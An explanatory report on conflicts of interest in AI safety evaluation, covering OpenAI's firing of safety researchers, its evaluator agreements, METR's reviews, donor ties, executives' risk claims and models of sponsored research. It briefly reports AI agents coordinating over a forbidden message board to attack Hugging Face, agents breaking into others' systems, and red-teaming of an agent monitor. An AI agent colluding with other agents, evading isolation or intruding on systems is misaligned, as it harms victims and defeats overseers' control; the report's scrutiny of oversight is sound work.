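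The three posted a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, without giving details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He thinks OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

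Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denied leaking any and called the stated reason a pretext.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the breach of trust went beyond what the letter mentioned, and the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no further details because it normally keeps employment matters private.

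Both sides connect the dismissals with information that may have gone to outsiders, so their accounts overlap more than the angry statements suggest. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He could have done so carefully and in good faith, and OpenAI could still have thought that what remained was sensitive. In that case both accounts could be honest, but OpenAI alone would still have decided what was too sensitive to share.

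The three researchers' explanation would be much more plausible if other OpenAI employees who shared similar material but hadn't criticised the company kept their jobs. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would show whether they did. Its silence is weak evidence either way, since employers often follow legal advice not to discuss dismissals.

Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't do so, at least in the following weeks. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. In November OpenAI signed a further agreement with METR.

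The dismissals could make employees more cautious even if OpenAI was right to fire all three. Staff know that colleagues who dealt with evaluators lost their jobs, but they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. The safest response is to tell evaluators less, even if that means withholding information OpenAI would have been happy to share.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. California had just sued the company, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

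| Evaluator | Subject | Notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak to freely |
| METR | Harmful behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the monitoring of models | METR sets its own priorities, but within access agreed with OpenAI |
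| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether finished models behave as intended | It sees only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but also publishes findings |

Many researchers thought this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees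 who aren't on the approved list.

The magazine Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had the final say over much of the investigation. It also reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, and it discloses this at the end of the article. Readers can check its claims about the investigation's terms against the evaluators' announcements.

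Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not to cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions, according to its announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

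The agreement is stricter about what Apollo learns from employees. For example, if an engineer told an Apollo researcher that OpenAI had switched off a safety monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof, perhaps in the monitor's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also keeps the engineer's account from the public if OpenAI doesn't confirm it and Apollo finds no independent proof.

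Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But its investors know that OpenAI is a possible buyer, and Goodfire's main readers will be the OpenAI researchers whose models it studies. That could make its work very useful for improving safety but a poor substitute for an outside check.

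Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners but considers Altman's promise unfulfilled. Both judgments seem right. OpenAI promised much more than it delivered, but it also let in organisations with a record of criticising labs, which a company that only wanted praise would probably have avoided.

### Unwelcome findings by dependent evaluators

METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, before any of these agreements. METR depended on OpenAI for access to internal records and staff, but it still revealed that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on a board they were not supposed to have. The finding was embarrassing for OpenAI, which had claimed to keep those agents isolated from one another.

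The short visits limited what the investigators could find, whether or not OpenAI censored anything. OpenAI first gave the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

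The investigation shows that an evaluator can depend on a lab for access and still publish damaging findings. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, though, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by refusing to cooperate. OpenAI would have different incentives if an evaluator found a serious incident that nobody else outside the company knew about.

METR has also criticised Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risks from AI systems that automate AI research were low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Part of the argument relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, but METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also found that the argument overlooked ways AI could speed up research well before it took over all of the work.

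In November, METR reviewed a later version of the same argument in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's unfavourable review in May did not end the relationship, as Anthropic later let METR into the company again.

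The same day, METR published a wider assessment of how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding was awkward because Amodei had spent the autumn calling for the industry to slow down. It may also have been partly welcome, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and many investors would like news of faster research. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

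Readers could check only part of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up too, which would increase the danger METR was describing.

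McCandlish's second reason is a serious one, because a recipe for faster AI development could do harm if others got it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR saw the evidence, so it is better able to judge, and in its report it doesn't accuse Anthropic of cutting anything merely to avoid embarrassment.

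The assessment isn't a good test of the terms that Anthropic announced in October, because it began months earlier under an arrangement that let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't public. The embedded team works under a rule that limits redactions to categories Anthropic and METR agreed on in advance. If that rule works, METR's later reports should contain more of the evidence behind its conclusions.

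### Donors, friends and free access

METR says it doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but does accept access and free use of models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Free use of a model resembles a compute grant, because it saves METR money and the company can withdraw it. METR probably couldn't test unreleased models without this arrangement, since nobody sells access to them.

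Donations pay for METR's other costs. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, according to its list of updates. With that much money from other sources, METR could keep operating if it lost a lab's goodwill, although it would then have fewer unreleased models to study.

Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That reply covers direct payments, but an early investor in a lab can also donate to safety research, and people who have worked or lived together can go easy on each other without being paid. METR's reviews of Anthropic since May are some evidence against such leniency. Comparing them with reviews of the same documents by people outside the social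 circle would provide better evidence.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, describes several of these connections, including one between Anthropic and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on how well they manage risk. According to the article, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on how it calculates its ratings. The article also reports that SaferAI has no published conflict-of-interest policy.

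SaferAI has repeatedly ranked Anthropic first while lowering its score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. These cuts are evidence against the idea that SaferAI simply rewards its funder's investment, but they don't rule it out, because a lab's reputation may depend more on its rank than on its score. Anthropic may well deserve first place. SaferAI publishes its 65 criteria, so raters with no connection to Tallinn could apply them to the same company documents and see whether the ranking changed.

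Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds a large part of AI safety research, mostly with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article reports no evidence that his job has influenced any grant.

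The article puts Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding at 30 to 40%, but its figures are unreliable. It gives $336 million first as the organisation's spending on AI safety since 2017, then as its spending on all causes since 2011. It also describes a pledge worth an estimated $37.8 billion as roughly seven times that sum, when it is more than 100 times as large. These errors cast doubt on the estimate of funding share but don't affect the personal connections the article describes.

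A research group can depend heavily on a few donors even when none of them interferes. Redwood Research's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when its expenses were $2.9 million. These figures may exaggerate the drop, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in its first year. Still, researchers may hold back criticism without any hint from the donor, as they may when a compute grant is due for renewal, particularly if the person who decides on the next grant has friends or relatives at an AI lab.

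The links may soon become much stronger. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, an estimated $37.8 billion. They haven't named the recipients. If 1% of that went to AI safety organisations, they would receive $378 million, more than five times the commitments that METR announced in August. Much of the field could then depend on a fortune made from Anthropic's shares. Unless the founders sold those shares first, the field's future budgets would rise and fall with the company's value.

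In these donors' defense, the people most willing to pay for safety research have usually worried about AI for years, and many of their friends work in the same small field. Tallinn was funding research on the dangers of AI long before Anthropic existed. Excluding every donor who has a friend at a lab or a stake in one could leave evaluators with less money and push them towards being paid by the labs themselves, as with Accenture. Unconnected donors would be better if there were enough of them.

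### Disagreements that never become public

Public disputes are an unrepresentative sample of disagreements. People are more likely to go public when they have a reputation, savings or another job to fall back on, or have already lost what they feared losing. Gebru was well known before she left Google, and the three OpenAI researchers spoke only after the company dismissed them. There is no public record when a junior evaluator softens a sentence because her employer needs access next year.

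The number of public disputes doesn't show how often evaluators soften their findings. Suppose that in each of two industries, 100 evaluators each find something a lab would dislike. In the first, 90 publish it without trouble, five soften it, and five end up in a public quarrel. In the second, 95 soften their findings and five quarrel publicly. Both industries have five known disputes. Readers will see many more critical reports from the first, but they can't tell whether the second has timid evaluators or safer AI models, because they don't know how many bad findings there were.

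The effect of the OpenAI dismissals is hard to judge for the same reason. If the dismissals frightened the remaining staff into silence, the public record would contain one prominent dispute followed by few or no others. It would look much the same if the three people dismissed had broken a clear rule and everyone else felt free to talk.

Evaluators could make some hidden disagreements visible without revealing secrets. Early examples are METR's table of redacted evidence and Apollo's right to report when a lab refuses to confirm a claim. After several reports, outsiders could compare how often each lab cut evidence or refused to confirm claims. They still couldn't count the findings that evaluators decided not to write down. Anonymous surveys of evaluators and lab staff might uncover some of those, if people trusted the surveys enough to answer honestly.

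## Public claims about AI risk compared with the speakers' interests

Most people hear about AI risks from chief executives, investors and famous scientists, not from safety papers or evaluators' reports. In September 2026, many of these speakers accused one another of making claims about the risks for financial gain. Some said chip makers and their allies play down the danger to keep selling chips. Others said AI labs and their investors exaggerate it to win favourable rules, customers or a higher valuation.

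The dispute began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of racing towards AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*. Within days Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported him.

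### The accusation against chip makers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work that underlies today's AI, told NDTV that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has a "large financial interest in not slowing down the progress of AI" because he wants to sell more chips. Hinton also thinks American politicians have put up little resistance because President Trump listens to Huang. Huang was Nvidia's chief executive at the time, and the company reinstated him on 23 November after a brief departure that month.

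Huang's critics sometimes oversimplify his position. On 14 September, at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he called the claim that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction "made up", according to the longer quotation in The Tribune's *If you want safe AI make sure labs are in control*. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, used the phrase in a headline as if Huang had meant worries about AI risk in general. Huang also called safety paramount and compared outside evaluators to financial auditors. He agreed that there should be several evaluators, in case someone influenced one.

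On 18 September, CBS released part of an interview in which Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, argued that Huang had hardened his position, because weeks earlier he had said companies should pause if they felt out of control. But Huang gave the same advice at a Salesforce conference only days before the CBS release, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). The advice is also compatible with the 0% estimate, because a company can lose control of a product without the world ending.

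Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's main message changed little over the autumn. He told one audience that companies should decide their own pace and that "we don't need any new laws" (Business Today, *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*). On 24 September he called fears of extinction a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). In Paris on 13 October he said that making AI more capable and making it safer were the same objective (Mediafax, *Șeful Nvidia spune că liderii din industria inteligenței artificiale trebuie să fie*). The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026) had reported much the same view two weeks earlier.

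A coordinated slowdown could cost Nvidia a great deal. Specht (2026) reports in *Who owns the AI alarm?* that after Amodei's essay, an index of semiconductor shares fell more than 5% in one session and Nvidia fell 3%. For a company worth $4 trillion or more, 3% is at least $120 billion, nearly twice what Nvidia's stakes in mainly private companies were worth in October. Nvidia gains when the labs it partly owns become more valuable, but it probably has far more to lose from weaker demand for chips.

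Huang's proposed solution also suits Nvidia's interests. He told Fortune that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented every recent incident in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. He said web browsers solved a similar problem by isolating websites from the rest of the computer. Nvidia had unveiled its own system for containing agents a few weeks earlier.

### The argument over open models

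Huang has also told European audiences that open models are their best chance of catching up with the United States. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*, points out that open models make it cheaper to build AI products while spending on hardware still goes to Nvidia. Nvidia is a major backer of Mistral, a French developer that trained its latest open model on 4,000 Nvidia processors.

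Altman has warned of a "tidal wave" of cybersecurity problems from open models, which compete with OpenAI's. His warning serves his company's interests, just as Huang's enthusiasm for open models serves Nvidia's. Both could be right, since anyone can inspect an open model for faults or try to remove its safeguards.

Altman said the world may have to accept "some bad things happening", including major hacks, in return for AI's benefits. Huang said nobody should accept any cybersecurity incidents. The labs would bear most of the cost of meeting Huang's stricter standard. Neither man's position matches how his critics portray him.

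### The accusation against AI labs

Huang told CBS that he couldn't make sense of lab leaders predicting catastrophe, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He admitted he didn't know what those reasons were but suggested that the labs wanted relief from existing laws (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He may have meant competition law, which can stop rivals from agreeing to slow down. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC official, has made that objection more directly, arguing that large AI companies shouldn't be able to coordinate in ways that keep out cheaper competitors.

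Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash, called the labs' appeals "self-serving" on 13 September, soon after Amodei's essay. Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;* lists his four reasons:

- Chatbots will never become artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), so there is nothing to slow down.
- Competitors are catching up, and a slowdown would protect the companies in front.
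- Companies about to sell shares need publicity, and claiming to be dangerously powerful provides it.
- Progress is slowing and share sales are slipping anyway, and the labs can present both as a responsible choice.

In November, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open models eroded their commercial lead, a point close to Burry's second.

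The labs' owners had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share sale that could value it at about $2 trillion, according to Globes. OpenAI had been expected to raise at least $60 billion in its own share sale, but Altman ruled out a sale in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work still to do on safety.

Burry has a stake as well, since he could make money if investors came to believe that AI was much weaker than advertised. Fortune (2025) reported that his fund had disclosed put options on Nvidia, which gain value when its shares fall. Moneywise's *Michael Burry calls AI tokenmaxxing 'crazy, rushed, temporary'* later described him as shorting the company, another way to bet on a fall. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* reported that in October he was hoping for a crash that would stop both labs' share sales.

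His strongest point is that a warning about a product can also advertise it. His explanation fits the history of the warnings less well. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.* notes that Anthropic has talked publicly about catastrophic risks for years, so it can't have invented them for a share sale in 2026, though it could still have timed its warnings to suit the sale.

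### Five tests

A listener can ask five questions about a claim like Huang's or Amodei's. Does it suit the speaker's interests? Did the speaker believe it before having those interests? Does the speaker stick to it when doing so harms those interests? Do people without the same interests agree? Can anyone check it?

Huang's claim in the Fortune interview that AI is "completely in our control" plainly suits a company that sells AI chips. There is little to show whether he held this view before he had a stake in selling hardware, because he co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has no record of opinions about modern AI from before then. He also advises labs to pause when they lose control, which could lose Nvidia some orders if they followed the advice. That counts slightly in his favour, but advice to other companies doesn't commit Nvidia to anything, and none of these reports describes Nvidia turning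 down a sale for safety reasons.

Burry bets against Nvidia, so he does not share Huang's financial interest, but he reaches a similar conclusion and says that humanity has nothing to fear from AI. Their reasons differ. Huang thinks AI is very powerful and that good engineering can control it, while Burry thinks today's chatbots will never really reason. If Burry is right, Nvidia's customers are wasting their money. Because their premises are incompatible, each one's agreement adds little support to the other's argument.

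Some of Huang's claims are easy to check. Investigators could review the incident reports to see whether better containment would have stopped each break-in, and independent researchers could try to get agents out of Nvidia's own system. His 0% estimate of extinction risk is harder to check. If the true risk were 10%, the world would still have a 90% chance of surviving, so reaching 2031 safely would hardly prove him right. He is right that nobody can measure a 10% chance of extinction the way an insurer measures the risk of a house fire, but nobody can measure his 0% that way either.

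The comparison is more mixed for Amodei's call for a slower pace. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's position and make it look responsible, but it could also delay its products and invite regulation that would bind it. In 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. He was working at Google, so he had industry ties, but he had no Anthropic shares to promote. The paper is evidence of a long-standing interest in safety, though it doesn't show that he already wanted the industry to slow down.

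Amodei does less well when judged by what he has given up for his warnings. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators who published awkward findings, but one finding was that in October it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Globes, it also kept to its plans for a share sale after his essay. Amodei could answer that he asked for a coordinated slowdown, and that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies would overtake it. That may be true, but it is also a very convenient belief for the head of an AI company, because it allows him to warn about the race while continuing to compete.

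Altman gave up more by postponing OpenAI's share sale, if the sale would otherwise have gone ahead. Like Burry, Specht says investors think better of a company that delays for moral reasons than of one that delays because the market has weakened. Documents from before September showing whether OpenAI's bankers already expected a delay would help settle whether the sale would have gone ahead.

Amodei's most specific prediction is that within six to twelve months AI agents could be capable of taking over large parts of the internet. Researchers can partly test this by September 2027 if they measure what agents do on isolated copies of real networks. But he said "could", so if no such attack happens, his supporters can say that agents were capable of one and that precautions prevented it.

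Hinton told NDTV that AI companies say they want regulation but generally oppose particular proposals. This suggests that the labs' positions on specific rules that would bind them as tightly as their competitors are a better test of their sincerity than their essays.

### People who gave something up

Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than anything a chief executive said that month. Anthropic's employees don't own their shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

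He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he could benefit if frightening stories about AI make investors more excited about the whole industry. But he attacked OpenAI in the same post, which was unlikely to raise its value. His announcement also got more than 115 million views and made him famous, and people sometimes want attention more than money.

Coxon gave up the shares, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said, but he could still be wrong. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. His testimony is therefore good evidence for his claim that some people building AI really think it could kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

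Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Dnews reports that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Unlike Coxon, Hubinger did not give up his job when he spoke. But his remark does not fit well with the theory that these warnings are marketing. A company preparing to sell shares might like investors to hear that its product is extraordinarily powerful, but it is unlikely to want its head of alignment science to tell them that it has no plan.

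Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He was in his seventies with a distinguished career behind him, so he probably had less to lose by leaving than a young researcher would have. More importantly, he no longer has an employer to please when he criticises Google's competitors or suppliers.

Huang said that people who expect AI to end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it". Coxon and Hinton did roughly that, so his suspicion of ulterior motives can only apply to those who stayed. But he overlooks that some researchers joined AI labs because they were already worried and thought they could make the technology safer from inside. This is again a selection effect, and it would produce companies full of worried employees even if no one exaggerated the risk for marketing.

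Resignations are a biased sample in the other direction, because researchers who conclude that the danger is small have no reason to quit or to post about it, and nobody reports that they stayed.

### What AI researchers in general believe

A survey avoids some of this bias by asking people who haven't volunteered an opinion. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

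That is a lot of people, and they answered almost three years before the argument over share sales, so it is very hard to believe that the labs invented the worry. But around half or more gave a chance below 10%, which means many of them share Huang's view that the most alarming estimates are too high. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to fill in the survey.

These headline figures combine people from universities and companies and don't separate employees of chip makers from those of AI labs, so they can't show whether engineers at Nvidia worry less about AI than engineers at Anthropic. Even if they do, their jobs may not be the reason, since people who find AI alarming may prefer not to work for a chip maker. Researchers could learn more by recording each respondent's employer and shareholdings, and by surveying the same people again after some had changed jobs.

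### How much an interested person's word is worth

A speaker's interest in a claim makes it weaker evidence because the speaker might have made the claim even if it were false. For example, a listener might think an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. She asks an independent engineer, who calls safe systems safe 80% of the time and dangerous ones safe 20% of the time. If the engineer says "safe", the probability that the system is safe rises from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

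Now she asks the seller, which calls safe systems safe 95% of the time and dangerous ones safe 85% of the time. Its assurance raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. She has learned almost nothing, but she has no reason to think the system is less safe than before. People who treat Huang's chip sales as proof that AI is dangerous, or Anthropic's share sale as proof that it is harmless, mistake a speaker's financial interest for evidence that the claim is false.

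The same seller is more credible when it admits a problem. It calls a dangerous system dangerous 15% of the time and a safe one dangerous 5% of the time, so an admission raises the probability of danger from 50% to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05) = 75%. This is why Hubinger's remark about the missing plan deserves more weight than Huang's assurance that everything is under control. Amodei's warnings are harder to adjust for, because he has interests in both overstating and understating the risk, and an outsider can't easily tell which are stronger.

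These concerns about speakers' interests apply only to claims that people accept on someone's word. Huang's argument for containment doesn't depend on his honesty, because other engineers can build the containers and attack them. Researchers can also test Burry's claim that chatbots can't really reason, whatever he has bet on Nvidia's shares.

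## Formal models and controlled experiments on sponsored research

Studies of real careers and papers cannot easily separate influence from selection because company ties are not assigned at random. Theorists can get around this by simulating a scientific community in which only selection operates, and experimenters can do so by randomly assigning people to work for an interested party. Both methods are less realistic, and the work described here concerns drugs, company accounts, jars of coins and factory pollution, so it is not direct evidence about AI.

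### Biasing a field of honest researchers

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner concluded in *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017) that an industry could mislead a scientific community even if all its members stayed honest. This could happen if researchers used different methods, the community rewarded merit, and industry paid for some of the research.

Holman and Bruner's model adapts an earlier one by Kevin Zollman, in which simulated scientists run experiments, share the results and revise their beliefs. Holman and Bruner add methods that differ in how often they make a product look good. A company funds the scientists whose methods already favor its product, and the money lets them run more experiments. Productive scientists then have more influence over who enters the field and how newcomers work. The group ends up overrating the product, although the company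 never changed any scientist's mind.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* illustrates its model with the history of a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so researchers who measured those beats got good results. A large trial later found that some of the drugs made patients more likely to die.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the bias builds up. Ten groups each publish two papers a year. Five use a method that favours the product 80% of the time, and five use one that favours it 40% of the time. The sponsor then doubles the output of the first five. New groups replace the old ones in proportion to the number of papers each method produced, so in the next generation twice as many groups use the favourable method as use the other. The sponsor continues to double the output of the groups using the favourable method.

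| Stage | Papers using the favourable method | Papers using the other method | Papers that favour the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor (5 groups and 5 groups) | 10 | 10 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Sponsor doubles the first five groups' output | 20 | 10 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Next generation (10 groups and 5 groups) | 40 | 10 | 36 of 50 (72%) |

No researcher has changed a finding. After another generation the share would be about 76%, and it would keep rising towards 80%. If the sponsor withdrew after the third stage, the share would fall only to 67%, because the field would still have twice as many groups using the favourable method.

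A study comparing each researcher's papers before and after the sponsorship began would find no effect. To detect this kind of bias, a study would have to track how common each method is across the field. Sorting the papers by method would also help, since at every stage one method favours the product 80% of the time and the other 40%. Only readers who pool the papers would think the evidence for the product had become stronger.

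The example doesn't show that the sponsor did harm. If the product works well, the favourable method may be the more accurate one, and the sponsor has helped the field use it more. This will sometimes happen, because companies often know a lot about how to test their own products. But the sponsor would have funded the same groups even if their method had been less accurate.

Holman and Bruner found that independent funding, the obvious remedy, can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. Suppose a public funder pays for ten more papers at the second stage of the example. If it gives all the money to the most productive groups, which are the sponsored ones, the share of favourable papers rises from 67% to 70%, because rewarding past output partly rewards the company's earlier choices. If it divides the money equally between the two methods, the share falls to 65%.

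The model fits compute grants well, because chip makers have reason to prefer methods that need a lot of compute. If the favourable method in the example is the compute-heavy one, its share of all papers grows from 50% to 67% and then to 80%. The papers' conclusions might not be biased in either direction, but ways of studying safety that need less compute would become increasingly rare.

### Sharing only the convenient results

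A company can also mislead people with research it didn't fund. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model scientists comparing two options, one slightly better than the other. Policymakers in the model can't run experiments, so they learn from scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on real results, but only those in which the better option happened to do worse. The policymakers can become confident that the worse option is better, even when the scientists, who see all the results, reach the correct conclusion.

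The propagandist relies on studies that mislead by chance, and small studies do so more often than large ones. Suppose an old safeguard blocks 50% of attacks on an AI system and a new one blocks 55%. A hundred teams each test the new safeguard against ten attacks. In about 26 of these tests, it will block four or fewer, making it look worse than the old one. The old safeguard's maker could send a minister only those 26 reports, all accurate. If one team had run all 1,000 attacks instead, the chance of the new safeguard blocking fewer than half would have been below one in a thousand.

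This is an argument *for* compute grants. Academics who are short of processors run small experiments, which give anyone with a stake in the results more flukes to choose from. A grant that let them run larger experiments would make selective sharing harder.

### Assumptions behind the two models

Both models assume that there is a right answer and that the results of honest experiments either scatter around it or differ from it systematically. They also assume that the sponsor can recognise what serves its interests. This is easy for a drug company but may not be for an investor with shares in both open and closed AI labs, in which case the investor couldn't reliably pick the researchers or results that would make it money.

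The most important assumption is that the audience takes results more or less at face value. A policymaker who knew that the 26 reports came from a hundred would not be fooled, and neither would a reviewer who asked which method each paper used. The industrial selection model also assumes that productive researchers pass on their methods. If students regularly rejected their supervisors' methods, the bias would build up more slowly.

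The modellers choose how noisy the experiments are and how much money the sponsor has, and nobody has measured either for AI safety research, so the models can't show whether the bias in any actual field is 1% or 30%. They can still refute a common defence of company funding, that honest researchers are enough to keep a literature unbiased.

### Working for one side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether working for an interested party changes people's judgment, an effect that neither model includes.

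Their first experiment used 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037).

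The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but it is unclear whether the difference was statistically significant. Moore and colleagues report that it was not (p = 0.081), but their test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.046. Either the reported p-value or the test statistic is presumably a misprint.

An 8-point gap is modest, but the experiment gave the auditors little incentive to be biased. No company was really paying them, and they had good reason to be on their guard because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and their employer had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. On the other hand, the experiment had no penalty for approving bad accounts, and auditors who could lose their licences might be more careful.

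The second experiment put 112 people, mostly in their twenties, into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a fictional company, which a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. The advisers first wrote reports for their clients, then gave an estimate that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of the professors' figure.

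| | Sellers' advisers | Buyers' advisers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, average private estimate | $17.6 million | $9.8 million | $7.8 million |
| Third experiment, average private estimate | $16.5 million | $11.3 million | $5.2 million |

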